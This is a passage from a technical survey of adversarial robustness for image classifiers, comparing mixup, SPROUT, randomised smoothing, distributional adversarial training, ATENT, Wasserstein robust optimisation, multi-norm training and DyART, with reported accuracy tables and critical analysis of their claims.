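Zhang, Cisse and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with FGSM and a ten-step version of it, changing each pixel by at most four brightness levels. They attacked each network using its own gradients, then using adversarial examples made against a separate, ordinarily trained network.

| Attack | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup |
|---|---|---|
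| FGSM, own gradients | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| Ten steps, own gradients | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| FGSM, transferred | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Ten steps, transferred | 57.3% | 40.9% |

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" describes the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to FGSM than the network trained normally, which is the ratio of their accuracies, 24.8% and 9.3%. Against a ten-step attack, the accuracies fall to 0.4% and 0.1%, and the paper acknowledges that neither network is robust. The mixup network's top-five error under the ten-step attack is slightly worse, at 95.8% compared with 93.4%. Mixup does improve robustness to transferred attacks, but an attacker with access to the network has no reason to rely on one.

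In *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, Linjun Zhang, Deng and colleagues link mixup to robustness theoretically by expanding the mixup loss around the original examples. When λ is close to 1, the virtual image is the original plus a small step towards another image, so the expansion contains terms in the gradient of the model with respect to its input. Mixup therefore penalises some large gradients, as does training against small perturbations. For certain simple models, they prove that minimising the mixup loss approximately minimises an upper bound on an adversarial loss, and they suggest this explains the resistance to attacks such as FGSM. The argument describes the loss close to the training example, and a ten-step attack can recompute its direction where that description becomes inaccurate, which is probably why the theory is compatible with the 99.6% error.

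Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, state that neither mixup nor its variant for a network's internal features withstands multi-step attacks. They instead combine mixup with PGD, in a search that perturbs both images of a pair and adjusts the blending proportion to look for the worst point between the two neighbourhoods. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 49.8% for ordinary PGD training to 54.0%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test run here in a setting that needs less computation, accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 48.7%, a third of the gain under PGD. Clean accuracy fell from 83.3% to 79.8%. Most of the robustness appears to come from the search rather than from mixup.

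### Is adversarial training a kind of vicinal risk minimisation?

In *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed treating robust training methods in general as choices of vicinity, each written as a cross-entropy loss on a virtual input and a virtual label. The table below gives the main cases, including their own method, SPROUT. In it, p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, u gives every class the same probability, and β is a list of numbers that SPROUT learns.

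| Method | Virtual input | Virtual label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | x | y |
| Gaussian augmentation | x plus noise | y |
| Label smoothing | x | (1 − α)y + αu |
| Mixup | λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ | λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ |
| PGD training | PGD(x) | y |
| TRADES | PGD(x) | (1 − α)y + αp(PGD(x)) |
| SPROUT | blend of two noisy images | random label that depends on the blended label and β |

The table's entry for TRADES doesn't match the method. TRADES uses the true label as the target for the clean image, and the model's prediction for the clean image as the target for the attacked one. The entry omits the clean image and includes the model's prediction for the attacked image in that image's own target. It would be closer to use a vicinity with two points, the clean image with label y and the attacked image with label p(x). With 1/λ = 6 in the TRADES loss, the clean image would carry one seventh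 of the weight and the attacked image six sevenths.

A deeper problem with every adversarial entry is that its vicinity depends on the model. Chapelle and colleagues introduced densities to better estimate q, which is independent of the model. But two networks trained on the same photographs have different adversarial examples PGD(x), and a single network gets new ones after every update. An adversarial vicinity therefore does not estimate where real data lie. It deliberately puts weight on inputs that random sampling would almost never produce, and a bound that assumes a fixed vicinity does not automatically cover it.

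The robust risk equals the vicinal risk under the worst possible vicinity within Δ. The average loss over any distribution of allowed changes is at most the maximum loss, and a distribution concentrated entirely at the worst point attains that maximum. Adversarial training can therefore use the notation of vicinal risk minimisation, but it adds an adversary who chooses the vicinity after seeing the model. The notation covers both mixup and PGD training, whose results under a ten-step attack differ greatly, so a developer cannot choose a vicinity from the notation alone.

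### Did SPROUT beat PGD training?

SPROUT trains a model on adversarial labels instead of adversarial images. For each batch, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images, blends them by mixup, and draws the labels from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. One gradient step then adjusts the Dirichlet parameter β to raise the loss, while the usual step adjusts the model's weights θ to lower it. Ten passes over CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network took 2,728 seconds, compared with 14,246 for PGD training and 22,438 for TRADES.

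The reported accuracy is striking. The attacks in this comparison stay within a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.25% | 45.91% | 44.98% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.23% | 56.01% |
| SPROUT | 90.56% | 66.23% | 64.32% |

If this result held up, a method that never trains on an adversarial image would beat PGD training by 19 points against PGD attacks. Its accuracy would also be well above the 53.44% average that Bunzel found for the RobustBench models in 2026.

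Several of the paper's other results give reason to doubt SPROUT's reported robustness. In an appendix to the preprint of *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (2020), going from one random start to ten reduces SPROUT's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 64.58% to 61.00%. The PGD-trained model loses only 0.7 points and the TRADES model 0.3, which suggests that attacks on SPROUT get stuck more often. The appendix also reports 61.18% accuracy for SPROUT under 100-step PGD with 10 restarts, but the main comparison reports 64.32% for the same attack, and the appendix does not explain the difference.

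The tests of the separate components, on a smaller network called VGG-16, are more worrying. With the learned labels alone, accuracy was 29.64% after 20 steps of PGD and 9.77% after 100, whereas a PGD-trained VGG-16 lost only 0.3 points over the same increase. Since the longer attack removed two thirds of the remaining accuracy, the 20-step result mostly reflected how slowly the attack progressed. Cheng and colleagues credit the learned labels with the largest share of SPROUT's gain, but after 100 steps the labels alone are barely ahead of Gaussian noise alone, at 9.46%. Mixup alone has 0.08%. They also describe SPROUT's accuracy as close to the sum of what its three components achieve separately, but after 100 steps that sum is 19%, while the full method has 58.93%. The difference could come from a real interaction between the components or from stronger gradient masking.

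Some evidence favours SPROUT. It kept its lead at a budget of 0.03 when Cheng and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a margin-based loss in the attack, and accuracy levelled off beyond 100 steps. Their transfer test provides little evidence, because they made the adversarial examples against ordinarily trained networks, and the SPROUT and PGD-trained wide networks both lost only about 1.4 points. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 network, SPROUT reached 25.98% at a budget of about 4/255, against 32.96% for "free" adversarial training. Cheng and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned the settings for that network.

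They report no results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so the claim that SPROUT outperforms PGD training remains unconfirmed. Even AutoAttack might not be enough to confirm it, since a randomised CIFAR-10 ensemble in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) keeps 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper presents this result as a reason to design attacks around the particular model, and does not claim a robustness record.

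### Randomised smoothing: when random neighbours give a guarantee

Gaussian noise does lead to a guarantee if the model also uses it at test time. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of the input and answers with the most frequent class. For a linear classifier, an image at distance m from the boundary gets a share p = Φ(m/σ) of the votes for its class. Turning this around gives

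m = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

so the share of the votes reveals the margin without any search for the worst point.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this distance is safe for every classifier. If the leading class has a share p above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the winner of the vote. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one, which limits how many votes can change. For a given initial share, the leading class loses votes fastest when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. The margin of a linear classifier is therefore a lower bound on the safe distance for any neural network.

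The guarantee covers the vote, not the network's answer on a single image. An ordinary network often misclassifies noisy images, which splits the vote and shrinks the safe distance. Training on the Gaussian vicinity makes the vote more lopsided. The guarantee therefore depends on average performance on noisy copies, which is what the vicinal risk measures. Without the vote, the same training leaves a network vulnerable, as the 9.46% for Gaussian noise alone shows.

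The guarantee takes a lot of computation because the tester cannot observe p exactly and has to estimate a lower limit from a sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, that certifies a Euclidean distance of 0.62, and this takes 1,000 passes through the network for one image.

It also suits some threat models better than others. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, nearly three times the certified distance. Certifying that distance with 99% of the votes in agreement would take σ ≈ 0.75, and a classifier would rarely reach that level of agreement on the correct class with so much noise.

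## Can a distribution stand in for adversarial examples not yet seen?

A PGD example gives the model only one harmful point near each image. Random neighbours cover the whole area around the image but are almost never harmful. A distribution that favours harmful changes could supply harmful points across that area, and these might include some that a future attack would find. How much it can cover depends on whether the attacker uses a new search method within the training budget or makes changes that the budget never allowed, such as a large change to a few pixels.

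A new method of searching for adversarial examples can sharply reduce a defence's accuracy, even within the same perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues tested feature scattering, a published CIFAR-10 defence, at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 70.85% under 20-step PGD, but only 37.45% under an attack that moves the network's internal representation of an image towards that of an image from another class.

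### Why the distribution needs a reward for spread

Adversarial distributional training replaces the worst point near each image with the worst distribution pᵢ over the allowed changes:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over pᵢ of E[ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ], with δ drawn from pᵢ.

This gains nothing by itself, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst point, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training again. Dong and colleagues therefore add the entropy H(p) = −E[log p(δ)], which is larger the more evenly p spreads its probability. The inner problem becomes

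max over p of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λH(p).

The weight λ has nothing to do with the λ in TRADES or mixup. If p may be any distribution over Δ, the problem has an exact solution. Write L(δ) for the loss after the change δ, let Z be the sum (or integral) of exp(L(δ)/λ) over Δ, and define

p*(δ) = exp(L(δ)/λ) / Z.

Substituting log p* = L/λ − log Z into the objective gives, for every p,

E[L] + λH(p) = λ log Z − λ KL(p, p*),

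where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore largest when p = p*. The best distribution gives each change a probability proportional to exp(loss/λ).

Suppose only three changes are possible, with losses of 1, 2 and 3. At λ = 1, the exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum, 30.19, gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

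| λ | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 0.330 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 2.01 |

As λ increases from near zero to large values, the model shifts from training on the worst point, as in PGD training, to training on uniform noise, as in vicinal risk minimisation.

The entropy term also handles ties between equally bad points. In the counterexample by Latorre and colleagues, where the two points have gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1), the exponential distribution gives both the same weight, so the update uses the average gradient, (−0.5, 1). A small step of size η against this average lowers their losses by 0.5η and 2η, respectively.

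Choosing λ is harder for images than for three points, because entropy adds up over every number in the input, so the right λ depends on the input's size as well as on the loss. Take the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and let the loss be the fall in the cat image's score. A fall of 0.5 flips the answer, and an attacker can cause a fall of up to 0.96. With λ = 0.01, the exponential distribution lowers the score by only 0.01 on average, about as much as a typical draw of uniform noise moves it. With λ = 0.0001, the average fall is 0.66. λ has to be small because harmful changes are very rare among the allowed changes, and the distribution must give them much more weight to produce them often.

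### Three ways to learn the distribution

Nobody can compute Z for a network with 3,072 inputs, so Dong and colleagues search within simpler families of distributions. The most direct version gives each image its own Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number, and squashes the draws into the budget:

δ = ε · tanh(μ + σr), with r drawn from a standard normal distribution.

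Writing the random draw this way lets backpropagation compute how the loss and the entropy change with μ and σ. For each image, training takes seven gradient steps on μ and σ, with five random draws per step, so one pass over the data takes nearly five times as long as in PGD training.

To reduce computation, the second version trains a generator network that outputs μ and σ for any image in a single pass. The generator receives the image and two gradients of the classifier's loss, one at the image and one at its FGSM example. It learns alongside the classifier and can reuse patterns that work on many images. Training is nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

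A Gaussian may have the wrong shape, so in the third version the generator turns 64 random numbers and the image directly into a perturbation. This generator can produce distributions of many more shapes, but it gives no formula for the probability of a perturbation, so the entropy can't be calculated directly. Dong and colleagues instead train another network to recover the random numbers from the perturbation. If it can, different random numbers must lead to different perturbations, and how well it does this gives a lower bound on the entropy.

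To measure diversity, they generated several adversarial examples for each of 100 test images, targeting an ordinarily trained network rather than a robust one, and computed the average Euclidean distance between pairs. The distance was 1.95 for draws from the learned Gaussians and 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. This distance depends on the size of the perturbations as well as their variety. Two draws of uniform noise within the same perturbation budget are only about 1.42 apart, less than two PGD examples, because PGD pushes most values to the edge of the budget. The extra diversity did not weaken the attack, since the learned Gaussians reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for 20-step PGD.

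### Did the distributions cover new attacks?

Dong and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under every attack they tried. The last column gives the share of images that met this standard. The margin attack is PGD with a margin loss, and the feature attack is the one that defeated feature scattering.

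| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Margin attack | Feature attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 50.03% | 50.23% | 50.46% | 48.26% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 70.85% | 58.46% | 37.45% | 37.40% |
| Gaussian per image | 86.89% | 52.18% | 52.49% | 52.38% | 50.56% |
| Gaussian from a generator | 87.82% | 51.95% | 51.75% | 52.04% | 50.04% |
| Generator without a density | 88.00% | 52.28% | 52.65% | 51.89% | 49.81% |

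The per-image Gaussians improve on PGD training by 2.3 points under all attacks together, without a meaningful loss of clean accuracy. They also lead by 1.9 points under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the gain under all attacks is 2.6 points.

However, training on a distribution was supposed to generalise better to new attacks, and the table offers little evidence that it does. The distributions made the networks somewhat more robust, but the gain is about the same under PGD as under the attacks that PGD training never used. Adding all the other attacks to 20-step PGD lowers accuracy by 1.8 points for the PGD-trained network, 1.6 for the Gaussian one, and 2.5 with the most flexible distributions.

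The gain also depends on the baseline. When Dong and colleagues adopted better training settings from later work, including early stopping, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 54.20% with PGD training and 55.01% with the per-image Gaussians, a lead of only 0.8 points. Adding the Gaussians to TRADES, with its second term weighted by 6, raised accuracy under all attacks from 52.64% to 54.21%.

One comparison isolates the value of the distribution. Dong and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method whose generator produces a single adversarial example per image, using the same networks as in their own method. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 47.14% with the single example and 51.26% when the generator produced a Gaussian. The true difference may be smaller, because they could not reproduce the earlier method's published results.

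They give no results for AutoAttack, which Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, still treat as the reliable test. AutoAttack lowered the published figure for TRADES by more than three points, so it could easily change a lead of one or two points.

### ATENT: sampling instead of fitting

A developer can also draw samples from an exponential distribution without choosing a family of shapes. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, do this in a method called ATENT. For attacks that limit the Euclidean length of a change, they give a point x′ near the image x a probability proportional to

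exp( L(θ, x′, y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖² ).

This is the exponential solution at λ = 1, with a penalty on distance in place of a fixed budget. A larger γ keeps the samples closer to the image. ATENT draws them by Langevin dynamics, which mixes gradient steps with random noise:

x′ ← x′ + η( ∇L + γ(x − x′) ) + s√(2η) · r, with r drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The gradient moves the point towards higher loss, the γ term pulls it back towards the image, and the noise keeps it from settling at a peak. The points visited follow the exponential distribution if s = 1 and there are enough small steps. The model then trains on a running average of the losses at these points.

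For budgets that cap the change to each pixel, the distance penalty acts on only one pixel at a time, and training with it failed to converge. Jagatap and colleagues dropped the penalty and instead clipped the change at the final step.

ATENT's published settings make it much more like PGD than the theory suggests. Jagatap and colleagues scale the noise by s = 0.001, which is equivalent to setting λ = s² = 10⁻⁶. On CIFAR-10, ten steps of this noise move a pixel by about 1% of the budget. The running average gives 90% of its weight to the newest point. With these settings, ATENT therefore trains mostly on the end point of a gradient search from a random start.

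ATENT performs about as well as the best methods that train on a single adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ATENT network had 85.67% clean accuracy and 57.23% accuracy under 20-step PGD. PGD training with early stopping reached 56.80%, TRADES 56.61%, and MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples, 57.39%. Jagatap and colleagues chose the stopping point at which robust test accuracy peaked. This slightly favours ATENT, so its 0.4-point lead over PGD training is not strong evidence for sampling.

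One experiment with smaller networks used substantial noise in training to prepare them for randomised smoothing. The ATENT network was more accurate under a ten-step attack than a TRADES network trained with noise, at 64.53% against 61.03%. After smoothing, however, it was less accurate than the TRADES network, at 55.41% against 58.1%.

### Moving the whole dataset

All these methods limit the change to each image separately. Distributionally robust optimisation instead limits how far the whole data distribution may move, and trains for the worst distribution within that limit. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability, where c(x′, x) is the cost of moving an input from x to x′.

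Suppose four equally likely images lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the decision boundary. An attacker who may move each image by at most 0.5 cannot cause any of them to be misclassified. If the limit of 0.5 applies to the average distance instead, the attacker may move the images a total distance of 2. Moving the nearest image to the boundary uses 1, and the remaining 1 is enough to move half the probability of the second image there, so the error rate reaches 37.5%. A limit on the average therefore allows every attack that obeys the same limit on each image, as well as others that concentrate on vulnerable images.

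Ordinary adversarial training is a special case of distributionally robust training. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* that using the Wasserstein distance of infinite order, which measures the farthest any point moves instead of the average, produces the usual norm-bounded attack. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits Staib and Jegelka, and Sinha and colleagues, with the view that distributional robustness generalises adversarial robustness.

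Searching over all distributions sounds hopeless, but duality turns the problem into a search around each example. For any penalty γ ≥ 0 and any Q within Wasserstein distance ρ of the data distribution P,

average loss under Q ≤ γρ + E[ φ(x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where φ(x, y) = max over x′ of { L(θ, x′, y) − γc(x′, x) }.

Choosing the penalty γ to minimise the right-hand side makes the bound exact under general conditions. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha et al., 2017) fixes γ in advance instead of the radius ρ and trains on the penalised loss φ. If the original loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the objective maximised over x′ has a single peak, so gradient ascent can find the true maximum, which PGD is not guaranteed to do for a deep network.

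The search is easy only if the penalty weight γ is large enough for the penalty to outgrow the loss. Suppose that changing an input by δ raises the loss by δ + δ² and incurs a penalty of γδ²/2. With γ = 4, the search maximises δ − δ², which peaks at δ = 0.5. With γ = 2.2, the peak is at δ = 5. At γ = 2 or below, the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty, so there is no peak. Because a larger γ produces smaller shifts, the easy search works only for limited shifts, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, and the more sharply the loss curves, the smaller those shifts must be. Networks built from ReLUs have kinks, so they do not meet the smoothness condition. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the robustness this method gives as moderate and its overhead relative to ordinary training as small.

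When the bound holds, it covers every shift of size ρ, including ones nobody anticipated. But it limits only the average loss, so the loss on a particular image may still be very high. The size of a shift also depends on the cost function. Sliding a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values, so the result may fall far outside a small ball even though a person would hardly notice the change.

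For linear regression, Mehrabi and colleagues derive the exact worst-case risk. With a squared error, weights θ and a Wasserstein distance of order 2, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root, it is

( √(mean squared error) + ε‖θ‖ )²,

where ε is the largest shift allowed. If the mean squared error is 1, ‖θ‖ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the worst case is 1.44. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every input would raise the error only to 1.04, although with many inputs it moves each example much farther than 0.1. For classes that follow Gaussian distributions, with distance measured in Euclidean terms, Mehrabi and colleagues also prove that one linear classifier can have both the lowest ordinary risk and the lowest worst-case risk. The conflict between accuracy and robustness in the TRADES experiments is therefore not universal.

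Wasserstein training by itself searches for one worst x′ for each training example, as PGD does. The formula for φ has no entropy term, so nothing rewards varied examples. The approach is still used outside image classification. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies it to networks that manage financial risk. The method starts from an approximation of the worst distribution that is valid for small shifts, then searches a simpler set of distributions that includes the approximation.

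### Changes outside the budget

If an attacker adopts a new threat model, even a perfect search over Δ gives no guarantee against changes outside Δ. On CIFAR-10, a common Euclidean budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by half its range, about 16 times as much as a cap of 8/255 per value allows. But changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Each budget includes changes that the other excludes, so training on one leaves part of the other uncovered.

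One remedy is to train on attacks in several norms at once. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with others that do this. One averages the losses from attacks in different norms. Another, Multi Steepest Descent, tries a step in each norm at every stage of the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Extreme-norm adversarial training uses only the two norms at the ends of the range, one that caps the change to each value and one that caps the total size of all changes.

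Comparing such methods requires care with the metric. *Generalist++* defines union robustness as the average of the AutoAttack accuracies for two norms, but if an attacker can choose the norm, the relevant measure is the share of images on which the model resists both attacks. If a model resists one attack on 50% of images and the other on 60%, the average is 55%, but the share on which it resists both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

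*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports training against PGD attacks in three norms together on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Robust test accuracy was lower under these multi-norm attacks, and it improved with more training images or a stronger signal relative to the noise. An attacker with more options should lower accuracy, so the drop is not evidence that training on several norms reduces robustness to each. For language models, where these norms do not apply, developers use generative models to generate new prompts instead.

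### When adding attacks helped deepfake detectors, and when it hurt

A direct test is to leave one attack out of training and then test the model against it. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, did this with five detectors that classify face images as genuine or fake. They used FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA, an attack that also alters an image's frequency patterns. All three changed each pixel value by at most 9/255, so the experiment tests unseen attacks within one threat model. They trained the detectors on one collection of faces, with adversarial images making up 20% of the data, and tested them on that collection and a second one that contains a different kind of face swap.

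The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, first without adversarial training and then after training on the other two attacks. "Other detector" means the attacker built the images against a different architecture.

| Unseen attack | Same dataset, same detector | Same dataset, other detector | New dataset, same detector | New dataset, other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
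| PGD | 99.6% → 29.7% | 89.8% → 39.5% | 65.1% → 68.1% | 66.7% → 72.9% |
| FGSM | 71.7% → 29.7% | 56.5% → 38.9% | 48.4% → 55.5% | 49.2% → 56.5% |
| FPBA | 85.8% → 35.7% | 59.9% → 39.9% | 45.5% → 64.1% | 51.5% → 66.2% |

On familiar data, training on two attacks gave considerable protection against the third. On the new dataset, the same training made the unseen attack more successful in all six comparisons. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfitted to the traces left by the training attacks. Some errors under attack would probably have happened anyway, because the detectors are less accurate on the new dataset. But adversarial training slightly improved how well they separated genuine from fake images there when the images weren't attacked, so a general loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain why the unseen attack succeeded more often.

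Adding a second training attack did not always help, even on the original dataset. Training on PGD alone cut FPBA's average success rate across the five detectors to 29.5%, while training on both PGD and FGSM left it at 35.7%. The adversarial share of the data stayed at 20%, so adding FGSM halved the number of PGD examples, which may explain the worse result. A second attack clearly helped when PGD was the unseen attack. PGD's success rate was 50.6% after training on FGSM alone and 52.3% after training on FPBA alone, but 29.7% after training on both.

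Training on all three attacks reduced their average success rate to 1.1% on the original dataset when the attacker used the same architecture. That figure greatly overstates security, because Serrano and colleagues built the test images against the undefended detectors, whereas an attacker who studied the defence would target the retrained ones. With a different architecture, the rate was 20.1%, and it fell to 6.2% when the training images also came from attacks on all five detectors.

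On the new dataset, only training sets whose adversarial examples all came from FPBA lowered average attack success for both kinds of attacker. When the examples were built against each detector itself, FPBA training reduced the success rate from 53.0% to 47.5% for attackers using the detector's architecture and from 55.8% to 51.7% for those using a different one. Adding PGD and FGSM examples raised the rates to 59.1% and 60.8%, higher than with no adversarial training.

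## How does adversarial fine-tuning move the decision boundary?

Every update to a model's parameters shifts its decision boundary a little. Adversarial fine-tuning works if these shifts add up to larger margins around most images, including images outside the training set. An update that enlarges one image's margin can shrink another's, and a margin can also grow larger than necessary, which lowers clean accuracy.

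### The speed of the boundary

Write φ(x, θ) for the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It is positive where the classifier is right, negative where it is wrong, and zero on the decision boundary. Now follow a boundary point x̂ while training changes θ. The point stays on the boundary, so φ(x̂, θ) = 0 throughout, and differentiating with respect to time gives

∇ₓφ · dx̂/dt + ∇_θφ · dθ/dt = 0.

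The gradient ∇ₓφ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the correctly classified side, where the example lies. Dividing by its length gives the boundary's velocity in that direction:

v = −(∇_θφ · dθ/dt) / ‖∇ₓφ‖.

A positive v brings the boundary closer to the example, and a negative v enlarges the margin. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite sign, so its speed is the rate at which the margin grows. The paper also proves the formula for budgets that cap the change to each number in the input. Distance is then measured by the largest change to any one number, x̂ is the nearest boundary point by that distance, and ‖∇ₓφ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of its Euclidean length.

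The formula shows why adversarial examples make effective training points. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, a gradient step on a point x′ moves θ in the direction ∇_θφ(x′, θ). The margin grows if this direction has a positive inner product with ∇_θφ(x̂, θ), the gradient at the boundary point x̂. When x′ lies close to x̂, the two gradients are usually almost equal, so the inner product is positive. A clean image with a large margin is further from x̂, so its effect is less certain.

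### One step with two features

A linear classifier with weights (0.5, 2) answers "cat" when the score is positive. A cat with features (1, 0.2) scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. An attacker who lowers both features by the same amount reduces the score by 2.5 times that amount, so the margin is 0.9 ÷ 2.5 = 0.36. With a budget of ε = 0.4, the attacker can reach (0.6, −0.2), where the score is −0.1 and the answer is wrong.

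Suppose we now train on that adversarial point with the label "cat", using the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−score)) and a step of size 1. The update multiplies the input by 0.525, the probability that the model gives the wrong class, and adds the result to the weights, which become about (0.82, 1.90). The cat's score rises to 1.19 and the sum of the weights to 2.71, so the margin is now 0.44, and the attack fails. The speed formula gives nearly the same margin, 0.45, and differs slightly because it describes an infinitesimal step.

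The attack leaves the first feature positive but makes the second negative, so the update raises the first weight and lowers the second. The second feature is fragile because the model relies on it heavily even though its value is smaller than the attack budget. A step on the clean input would have raised both weights, to (0.79, 2.06).

That clean step would still have enlarged the margin, to 0.42, because it raises the useful first weight much more than the second. The difference between the methods grows with more steps. After 100 steps on the clean input, the weights are about (4.1, 2.7) and the margin is 0.68. After 100 steps on adversarial points, regenerated at every step, the weights are about (6.1, 0.13) and the margin is 0.98.

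### Updates that shrink vulnerable margins

Updates from different examples can conflict. The original classifier gives a second cat, with features (−0.3, 0.5), a score of 0.85 and a margin of 0.34, so it is vulnerable too. Its adversarial point is (−0.7, 0.1), and training on that point pushes the weights in nearly the opposite direction from training on the first cat's. If one step averages the two updates, they mostly cancel. The second cat's margin grows from 0.340 to 0.346, but the first cat's falls from 0.360 to 0.354, even though its adversarial example was in the batch.

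Xu and colleagues measured how often an adversarial training update shrinks an image's margin, using two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. For each network, they ran one update of ten-step PGD training on a batch of images and calculated the boundary's speed at every correctly classified image. The first network had trained only on clean images and had 85% clean accuracy and no robustness, which is the usual starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. The second had already trained on adversarial examples and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy under PGD. Of the images with margins below 8/255, the update shrank the margins of 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second.

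These figures, which come from single updates, show that PGD training moves the boundary closer to a sizeable minority of the most vulnerable images, even after the network has become fairly robust. They don't measure how many images end training with smaller margins than they started with, because a later update may restore margin lost in an earlier one.

### Training on the margin itself

PGD training raises the margin only indirectly, by lowering the loss at a point within the budget. Xu and colleagues propose Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which works on the margin R directly. It adds the following penalty for each correctly classified image to the ordinary loss on clean images:

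h(R) = (1/α) exp(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty falls as the margin grows, and falls more slowly at larger margins, so the training favours images close to the boundary. Beyond r₀, an image has no further influence on this part of the loss. To train on h, the developer needs its gradient with respect to θ, which follows from the speed formula:

∇_θ h(R) = h′(R) · ∇_θφ(x̂, θ) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂, θ)‖.

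An exact search for the nearest boundary point x̂ must consider the boundary with every other class, which is slow when there are many classes. DyART therefore replaces the highest score among the wrong classes with a smooth approximation that is never lower. The resulting "soft" boundary lies slightly closer to the image than the real one, so the distance to it never overstates the margin. DyART also needs a few passes of ordinary training first, because it can only enlarge the margins of images that the model already classifies correctly.

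Xu and colleagues ran one DyART update on the same batch and two networks. In the network trained on clean images, 15.3% of images within 4/255 of the boundary had shrinking margins, compared with 29.2% under PGD training. DyART's exponential weighting, which favors images closer to the boundary, probably explains little of this difference. With the paper's CIFAR-10 setting of α = 3 and pixel values between 0 and 1, an image on the boundary gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one at the cut-off of 16/255. The difference seems more likely to come from following the gradient of the margin and ignoring images beyond the cut-off.

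The gain in robustness is much smaller than the reduction in conflicts. The table gives accuracy for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at three budgets.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART has 1.5 points more robust accuracy than PGD training at 8/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. At that budget, its robust accuracy differs from that of TRADES by no more than about the variation between runs, but its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher. TRADES is more robust at 16/255, as one would expect if DyART emphasizes images that already have a moderate margin less.

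In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tested which components of DyART matter by adding parts of it to an older method by Elsayed and colleagues, which estimates the margin by treating the scores as linear around the clean image. All the networks below are VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10. APGD-CE is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that maximises cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
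|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear margin estimate | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Same, after ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| Same, with the exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
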